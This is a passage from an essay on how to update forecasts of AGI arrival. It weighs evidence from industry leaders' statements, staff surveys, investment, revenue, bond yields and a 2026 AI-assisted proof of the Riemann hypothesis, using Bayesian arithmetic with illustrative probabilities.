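Elon Musk's dates, by contrast, keep moving. The forecast he made in April 2024 was for about 20 months later, and it missed. The one he made in August 2026 is for about 16 months later. When someone's expected wait stays roughly the same as the years pass, a new date from them is almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

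Changes in one person's forecasts can be more informative than the forecasts themselves. If a leader always names dates ten years too early, comparing this year's forecast with last year's cancels out the bias. Hassabis's statement that he is "updating nearer and nearer" is slightly better evidence than his estimate of two or three years. The advantage is small because his bias may have grown along with his company's need for investment and staff.

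### What insiders know

Insiders see models before the public does, as people often tell sceptics, but usually only by months, and a lead of months can't by itself explain a two-decade gap between forecasts. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of the public ones, outsiders will see the same abilities six months later and can update their forecasts then. Inside knowledge should therefore count for more in forecasts of next year's models than in forecasts of AGI.

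The main exception is evidence that the pace of progress has changed. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is based largely on material the company redacted. If the finding is right, learning of it a few months early could move someone's AGI forecast by years.

Defenders of the companies also point out that the companies publish statements that hurt them. Such statements are more credible for that reason, provided they really are damaging. A report that a model is dangerous may embarrass its developer, but it also implies that the model is powerful. A report of disappointing sales has no such benefit for the company. In October 2026 OpenAI put its annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current pace, at about $50 billion. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), that was $20 billion less than it had told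 investors a month earlier. OpenAI had reason to prefer the higher number, so the lower one deserves more trust.

A prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, contains both kinds of statement. American law lets investors sue over false claims in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to report its revenue correctly when it filed one that month. Its warnings are weaker evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic is trying to automate its own research. But the company would have had to warn investors that it depends on that plan whether or not the plan was likely to work.

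Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a statement if the speaker would have preferred not to make it, or if events could clearly prove it wrong and the speaker would lose something if they did. Musk's predictions show why the speaker needs something to lose. His dates were precise, but he lost little by missing one, and he never took up Marcus's offers to bet. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much difference this can make.

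| Statement | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip seller declares that AGI has arrived | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 22% |
| A lab leader names an early date at no personal risk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A lab leader bets most of their wealth on an early date | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 43% |
| A lab leader tells investors that progress has stalled | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |

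### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs.

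*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that it covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, median American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public. Even 5.4% is about twice the usual rate, so the public was not sceptical either.

Anthropic's employees have more experience with AI than the public. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In Anthropic's expectations survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut a suitable task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the members of the public who used AI at work. But METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced developers can believe AI is speeding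 them up when it is slowing them down. Staff and the public also largely agreed about what AI could already do, and disagreed mainly about the future, where experience helps less.

There is also good evidence of selection among employees. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic asks job applicants a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. This probably makes the staff more sincere, but it also favours people who believe in the company's mission, which assumes that AI will soon be very powerful. Once hired, employees hear the same ideas from Amodei. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how he leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have produced a shared "constellation of beliefs".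 The views of the roughly 1,200 employees who expect a Nobel-level discovery are therefore far from independent.

Anthropic could find out more by asking new recruits these questions on their first day. If they already answer like long-serving staff, selection explains most of the gap. If their answers change during their first year, the cause is either experience or the company's culture. Until someone does this, a forecaster might assume that such a result has a probability of 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is far, which would raise a 20% forecast of near AGI to 23%. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much narrower achievement than AGI, so the staff could be right about it even if AGI is far away.

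### What investment implies about probability

People often take the huge sums that companies spend on AI as a sign that well-informed investors think AGI is likely. Simple arithmetic shows how little confidence the spending requires. Suppose that investors put in $1 trillion, and that AGI would return $20 trillion to them while anything less would return nothing. If *p* is the chance of AGI, they break even when:

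*p* × $20 trillion = $1 trillion

This gives a 5% chance. The calculation ignores discounting, which accounts for investors wanting more money back if they have to wait for it. Other assumptions give different answers.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| AGI returns $20 trillion and anything else returns nothing | 5% |
| The same, but the money arrives after ten years and investors want 10% a year | 13% |
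| No discounting, and ordinary AI products return $0.8 trillion if AGI never comes | 1% |

Spending on this scale is evidence that investors don't consider AGI nearly impossible. But investors would spend the money whether they gave it a 10% or a 90% chance, and many of them may be investing for reasons other than AGI.

In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts seven deals in which Anthropic committed to buy $630 billion of computing capacity. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of this, or $441 billion. That equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for it, but doesn't need to build AGI.

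Share prices are an equally poor guide. Before its listing, Anthropic anticipated a value of $1.8 to $2 trillion. By late November it was worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). This shortfall does not mean that AGI had become half as likely.

### The argument from interest rates

Some economists think that bond markets are a better place to look for investors' beliefs about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money. In the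 simplest model:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When *γ* is 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

Investors are never certain of the future, so the model has to average over possible futures. The next table shows the ten-year real interest rate for investors with a *γ* of 1 and no impatience.

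| What investors expect over the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 2.0% |
| A 20% chance of 20% growth a year, otherwise 2% | 3.8% |
| A 50% chance of 20% growth a year, otherwise 2% | 7.4% |
| A 20% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 4.3% |

In the second row, average expected growth is 5.6%, but the interest rate is only 3.8% because investors value a safe bond mainly for the futures in which they don't get rich. Even so, a 20% chance of an AI boom nearly doubles the rate, which should be easy to notice.

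When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Sceptics took up the first possibility. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites interest rates and asset prices as signs that investors didn't expect AGI, and suggests that the prices of "AGI assets" would be high if they did. Shares in AI companies have since become very expensive, so a sceptic who accepted that test in 2023 has to count the change as evidence for AGI, however weak.

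Critics doubt that expecting AGI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can take different forms. For instance, someone who expects AI to invent medical treatments that nobody can buy today has a reason to save for them. Fear of extinction may not raise rates either. Someone who borrows and spends because the world is about to end will be ruined if it doesn't, so even people who fear a catastrophe may plan for the case in which they survive. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, gives a reason to expect higher rates. In its model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour, and the resulting competition for wealth pushes interest rates up further.

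*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond markets react to AI news. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The yields, or interest rates, on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that yields would instead rise if investors took a release as a sign of faster growth.

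The fall in yields could have been chance, since there were only 30 releases and many other things affect bond prices. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi compared yield changes around the real dates with changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a change this large within 15 trading days of a release would have a probability of about 4% if releases had no effect. For 30 trading days, the probability was about 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users moved their median AGI date earlier.

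Economists disagree about what the fall in yields means. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" on the basis of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, because falling yields suggest that investors expected less growth or less risk of catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI releases affect the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI. They list several ways good news about AI could lower yields, such as by enriching people who save a lot or by improving the government's finances and so making its debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed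 models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

If economists can't agree on whether expecting AGI would raise or lower interest rates, a forecaster can't infer much from the level of rates. High and low rates both have likelihood ratios close to 1. The bond studies are evidence that investors consider AI important, but not that they expect AGI by any particular date. Even a clear market signal would only show what investors believe, and most of them see the same public evidence as everyone else.

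### The expert-systems boom

The AI industry can grow very quickly without AGI being near, as it did in the 1980s. Companies were using expert systems, which were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

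Expert systems saved customers real money, so it was reasonable to buy them. But the industry shrank soon afterwards because the systems handled uncertainty badly, couldn't learn from experience and were hard to maintain. Every new task also needed its own set of rules, so sales could grow enormously without any system becoming more general.

The main difference in the present boom is that companies sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students. Rising sales are therefore stronger evidence of generality than they were in 1988, but they don't show how close that generality is to AGI.

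### Investment as a cause of progress

Investment is a sign of what investors believe, but it also pays for chips, which make AI better whether or not the investors are right. So even a sceptic who correctly dismisses investors' opinions may have to move a forecast earlier because of the chips their money buys.

In an example with invented numbers, AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective computing power, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Better chips and methods triple effective computing power every year, and rising spending doubles it again, so it grows sixfold a year and AGI is log(1,000)/log(6) = 3.9 years away. If spending stops growing, effective computing power only triples each year, and AGI is 6.3 years away. The growth in spending therefore brings AGI about two and a half years closer, even if every investor loses money.

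This argument holds only if computing power is what AI lacks. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, as Marcus and Brooks suspect, more chips will help researchers test ideas but won't guarantee they find the right one. Much of the money in the 1980s went into writing rules and specialised computers, and neither led towards general intelligence. Today's chips are more flexible, since researchers could use them to train quite different kinds of neural network.

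Forecasters also have to consider that investors might stop covering AI companies' losses, in which case spending might fall sharply and AGI might come later. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). But if that happened, someone else could buy the chips cheaply. Anthropic would also still owe $441 billion under contracts it can't cancel, though it might not pay if it went bankrupt.

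As with any evidence, only spending that a forecaster didn't already expect should change the forecast.

### Revenue

Revenue is better evidence than investment because it depends on what AI does for customers now, rather than on what investors think it might do later. A manager can buy a coding tool without having any opinion about AGI, and can cancel if the tool doesn't work. Excitement can persuade companies to try a product but rarely keeps them paying for years.

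| Late-2026 figures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 50% | 45% |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.8 billion |
| Quarterly operating loss, according to the Financial Times | $13.5 billion | $567 million |

The last row comes from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The two measures probably differ because companies leave some costs, such as paying staff in shares, out of their adjusted results. Anthropic also reported an $80 billion loss for the first half of the year, but nearly all of it was an accounting effect. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did notes that holders could exchange for its shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

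OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107 billion at an annual rate. At the end of 2025, the annual rate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $30.4 billion, about twice what forecasters had expected. The annual rate therefore more than tripled in nine months, even though the later figure leaves out xAI.

Sceptics object that AI companies sell their products below cost, so revenue exaggerates how much customers value them. This was a fair description of Anthropic in 2025, when it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the last quarter of that year, its sales brought in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Tully shows that this had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

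The objection still partly applies to OpenAI, which spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. But part of that spending goes into developing future models, so an overall loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each sale. If it does, the effect of higher prices on revenue depends on how much less customers would buy. Revenue would stay the same if customers bought half as much at double the price, but if they bought much less than half as much, today's revenue would overstate what the product is worth to them.

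A single company's sales can also mislead because customers move between rivals, so the industry's total revenue is a better measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Someone who moved a forecast earlier when revenue beat expectations should move it slightly later for a shortfall, unless competitors gained what OpenAI lost.

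AI companies would also earn large revenue if AI became as useful as electricity but never became AGI, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Suppose a forecaster thought revenue was 50% likely to triple this year if AGI was near and 30% likely if it was far. The ratio is 1.67, so if revenue did triple, the forecaster's probability that AGI is near would rise from 20% to 29%. What customers buy also matters. Anthropic's business customers come mainly for its coding tools, so its revenue is strong evidence that AI can help to write software. Similar growth in many unrelated occupations, with companies handing whole jobs to AI, would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near.

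## A worked update: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good case for working through a full update because it came on a single day, years before most forecasters expected it. They could not adjust to it gradually, as they can to quarterly revenue figures.

### How the proof came about

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip one unit wide, and Riemann thought they all lie exactly on its centre line. If he was right, the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*n*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, worth $1 million each.

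AI companies had been getting closer to a proof for some time. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a smaller new result, which Alpöge and a colleague examined. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. One showed that no zero is more than 3/8 from the centre line. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out any distance short of 1/2. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

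Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same claim about a larger family of functions. He released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no readable paper, because written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem, and he found the corresponding setting for the real one. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is modeled on an older argument that relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude suggested building a substitute from a chain of operations called theta lifts, with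 √*X* steps for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he counts tens of such moments.

Alpöge has a reason to give his employer's model generous credit, but mathematicians also have a reason to keep the credit for themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed a human to guide the model. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

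### How other people checked it

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them. The first is whether the formal statement, written in Lean, means the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematics. The others are whether the code compiles, whether the result it proves is that statement, and whether it takes advantage of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step.

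The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four a day after the announcement. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of the public library mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, assuming only set theory, that they cannot accept a false result.

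That last step matters because Lean has had kernel bugs that let people prove that 0 = 1. Aaronson knew this, but on the day of the announcement he still bet that the proof would stand. He reasoned that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

Outsiders checked the proof quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by that evening Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and two independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the short version passed all of Rubinstein's checks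 the next day.

So the result is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein has also used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and leaves their full proofs to the Lean code.

### What forecasters had expected

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) collects several of the forecasts. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was that the hypothesis would be settled in 2035. A month before, the mathematician Terence Tao had reportedly suggested 2050, though Häggström's source is someone else's post on X. In September 2024, 26 months before the proof, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by mentioning the ambition of having AI solve the problem.

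The Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz points out that many users rarely revise their forecasts, so forecasters in November probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026. Claude was no better at predicting the proof. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, it estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

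The median expert on the LEAP panel had given a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year over fifteen years for all six open problems combined. OpenAI had probably already met the panel's condition in September, with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, mentions a heated dispute over how much of that proof was due to AI.

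A few people predicted the Riemann proof. One commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. But a popular blog has so many commenters that, for almost any event, some of them will have predicted it.

### Why a test named in advance counts for more

People are often tempted to treat an impressive AI result, once it arrives, as the test AI had to pass. This is a selection effect, even if nobody intends it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a post about the proof. He wrote that people could reasonably ask whether earlier results came from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but he argued that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign.

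There is some record of this. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who later checked the proof on its first day, said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström remembered another example, a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the language model GPT-2, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead.

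An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether a forecaster names the problem in advance. Suppose AI has a 0.10 probability of solving a particular famous problem this year if AGI will arrive by 2039, and 0.02 if it will arrive later or never. Success on that problem has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a 20% forecast to 56%. Now suppose there are twenty such problems with independent chances, and the forecaster picks whichever one AI solves. The likelihood ratio for at least one success is only 2.6, which raises the same 20% forecast to 40%.

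The proof also does well on most of the other questions to ask about a demonstration. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so Claude can't have memorised it, and anyone with enough computing power could check the result. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts its models made at famous problems, but this matters less for a problem this hard. Alpöge's help is the main reason to give the proof less weight as evidence.

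A test named in advance can still measure the wrong thing, as the early hopes for chess showed. Marcus's comparison of the Riemann proof with Deep Blue is therefore a serious objection, and a forecaster has to allow for it when choosing probabilities.

### Two forecasters, one proof

The LEAP panel's answers from spring 2026 can serve as the prior. They imply a probability of roughly 20% that AGI arrives by 2039, 20% for 2040 to 2050, 20% for 2051 to 2065, and 40% for later or never. For each period, the forecaster then has to estimate how likely AI was to help prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if AGI arrives in that period. Nobody can measure these likelihoods, so the ones below are only illustrations.

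An enthusiast who thinks that mathematics is a good guide to general ability might choose likelihoods of 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.020, 0.008, 0.004 and 0.004, and dividing each of these by their total, 0.036, gives the new forecast. A sceptic who thinks that checkable mathematics is a poor guide to general ability might choose 0.05, 0.04, 0.035 and 0.03.

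| AGI arrives | Prior | Enthusiast's likelihood | Enthusiast's new forecast | Sceptic's likelihood | Sceptic's new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 0.10 | 56% | 0.05 | 27% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 0.04 | 22% | 0.04 | 22% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 0.02 | 11% | 0.035 | 19% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0.01 | 11% | 0.03 | 32% |

Both started with a median date in the late 2050s. The enthusiast's median is now before 2039, and the sceptic's is about 2051. Even the sceptic's median moved, because the proof was still somewhat more likely if AGI is near.

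The enthusiast had given the proof a total probability of 3.6% and the sceptic 3.7%, so it surprised them about equally. They update by different amounts because the enthusiast thought the proof ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it arrives after 2065 or never, while the sceptic thought it less than twice as likely. A forecaster therefore can't work out how far to update from surprise alone. Halving all four of a forecaster's likelihoods would halve the probability they gave the proof but leave their new forecast the same.

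The proof was about equally likely under both views, so it also provides almost no evidence about which is right. Someone who trusted the two views equally before should still do so, and would now put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 41%.

The prior dates from April and May, before OpenAI's results of September and October. If a forecaster has already moved from 20% to 43% because of those results, a ratio of 3, and thinks the whole year's mathematics deserves a ratio of 5, the Riemann proof should multiply the odds by only 5/3. That raises the forecast from 43% to 56%. Multiplying the odds at 43% by the full 5 would give 79%, which counts the earlier results twice.

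With the same likelihoods, the enthusiast should have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2039 from 20% to just under 19% if a year had passed without a proof.

### How sceptics responded

Marcus correctly wrote that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it, but a forecast is about when AGI will arrive. His other main argument is more relevant. In 2024 he predicted that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. That prediction is the best reason to prefer the sceptic's likelihoods.

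Marcus's description of the proof as brute force has held up less well. He noted that it was 250,000 pages long and that he had not heard of any new techniques in it. Alpöge's statement had already described some, and within three days of his article the short version showed that most of the length was unnecessary. Marcus also quotes Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the problem "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". A forecaster can agree and still ask whether the training that produced the proof could also produce a better negotiator.

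De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that AI's proofs have given nobody any insight. This is a good point about what mathematics is for, and it has some bearing on AGI because explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's job. But the claim about insight can't be true of all AI mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already unpacked October's partial result, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

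Another response, which Häggström calls "mostly cope", is that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might also be easier to find than expected. If the Riemann hypothesis was easier than it seemed, the proof is weaker evidence of great ability. But people would then have overestimated its difficulty for more than 150 years, which is a reason to doubt anyone's sense of which intellectual problems are out of reach.

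### What would decide between them

The enthusiast and the sceptic disagree about how far success at checkable mathematics carries over to other work, and several kinds of evidence could settle the question.

One open question is how the AI found its results. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, failure rate or training data. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model wrote whole proofs before Lean checked them, or made repeated attempts with Lean correcting it. Marcus concluded that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean with no generality. The same questions apply to Claude. If it depended on Lean to reject thousands of bad ideas, its methods may not work in fields that have no way to reject them. If it found the main ideas first and used Lean mostly to confirm them, as Alpöge's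 story about theta lifts suggests, the sceptical case is weaker. Anthropic could help answer these questions by publishing the working records, including the failed attempts.

Results in fields without a proof checker would be more direct evidence. In November, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful. Suppose the enthusiast gives a 60% chance that the staff will find some useful by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives 20%. Someone who gave both views equal weight should raise the enthusiast's weight from 50% to 75% if the staff do, and lower it to 33% if they don't. Changing only these weights would move the 41% forecast to 48% in the first case and 37% in the second.

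AI research itself may be the most important field for these methods to carry over to. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. AGI could then come early even if the sceptic is right that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to contracts or medicine, because AI would first speed up the research that leads to AGI. The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI research can be tested in this way. A program can measure within hours whether a new method trains a small model faster, but predicting whether a research direction will prove useful in two years is closer to the judgement tasks that models still do badly. Häggström expects AI to be able to start a cycle of self-improvement within months. If research at the leading companies hasn't clearly accelerated by the end of 2027, that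 would be strong evidence for the sceptic's view.

### The market on P versus NP

The proof also changed forecasts about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. On one real-money prediction market, the implied chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within a week of the Riemann proof.

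The jump from 5% to 50% was correct only if the evidence justified multiplying the odds by 19. The enthusiast's likelihood ratio of 5 would have raised a 5% forecast only to 21%. If 5% had been a sound estimate, the price should have had at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 50%.

Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low to begin with, and he has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. The first two claims are compatible. If the right price beforehand was 15%, a likelihood ratio of 5 would justify 47%. Traders may have been both correcting an old mistake and responding to the news. Few people may have been watching the market before, since even Mowshowitz hadn't known it existed.

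The prices for different dates are easier to criticise, because they don't fit together. The same market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution by the end of 2026, which was 37 days away. At that rate, the chance before 2028 would be about 85%. A 50% chance before 2028 implies only about 6% for the first 37 days. A higher price for the first weeks would make sense if traders believed someone had already found a proof and was waiting to publish it. Otherwise, the chance per month should rise over time, since AI models are likely to improve. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the 16% was too high and the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

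Anyone forecasting AGI can run the same check. If a person's estimated chance of AGI by the end of next year jumps after some news, but their estimate for 2035 barely changes, they have probably reacted to the excitement.

### Keeping a record

The best way to avoid both overreaction and stubbornness is to write down in advance what would count as evidence. A useful entry includes the event, the deadline, the two probabilities and the new forecast for each result. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2039 writes down three tests for the end of 2027.

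| Test | Probability if AGI arrives by 2039 | Probability otherwise | 40% becomes, if it happens | 40% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to settle P versus NP | 0.15 | 0.08 | 56% | 38% |
| METR's staff find an AI-designed test useful | 0.60 | 0.30 | 57% | 28% |
| AI completes 90% of projects in the Remote Labor Index | 0.70 | 0.40 | 54% | 25% |

The table makes it awkward to change the rules later. A sceptic who wrote down a forecast of 56% if P versus NP is solved can't dismiss the solution as one more checkable problem, and an enthusiast who wrote down 25% for a disappointing score can't explain the score away. The tests overlap, so if two of them succeed, the forecaster should reconsider the second ratio before multiplying. Häggström's false memory of the 2019 essay is a reason to keep the record in writing. He had no motive to misremember the essay, but he would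 have cited it for the wrong problem if he hadn't checked.

Old forecasts are worth keeping as well. In 2025, several well-known forecasters, including Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. This doesn't prove that they overreacted, since sound forecasts change direction when the evidence does. In 2025 some of the progress they had thought possible didn't happen, and in 2026 the time horizons of new models grew faster than the old trend.

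Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares movement with the fall in uncertainty, can help tell the difference. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a 40% chance at the start of 2025, lowered it to 30% that autumn and raised it to 45% in 2026. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, was 0.0325. Uncertainty rose from 0.24 to 0.2475, so the forecaster ended up slightly less certain. If this happens every year, the forecaster should make smaller changes.

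A simpler check is to compare the direction of each revision with that of the next. Frequent reversals suggest overreaction, while a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is moving too little. The Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 in November, and then the proof arrived. As AI solved one famous problem after another that summer and autumn, Metaculus users moved their forecasts in the right direction, but much too slowly.
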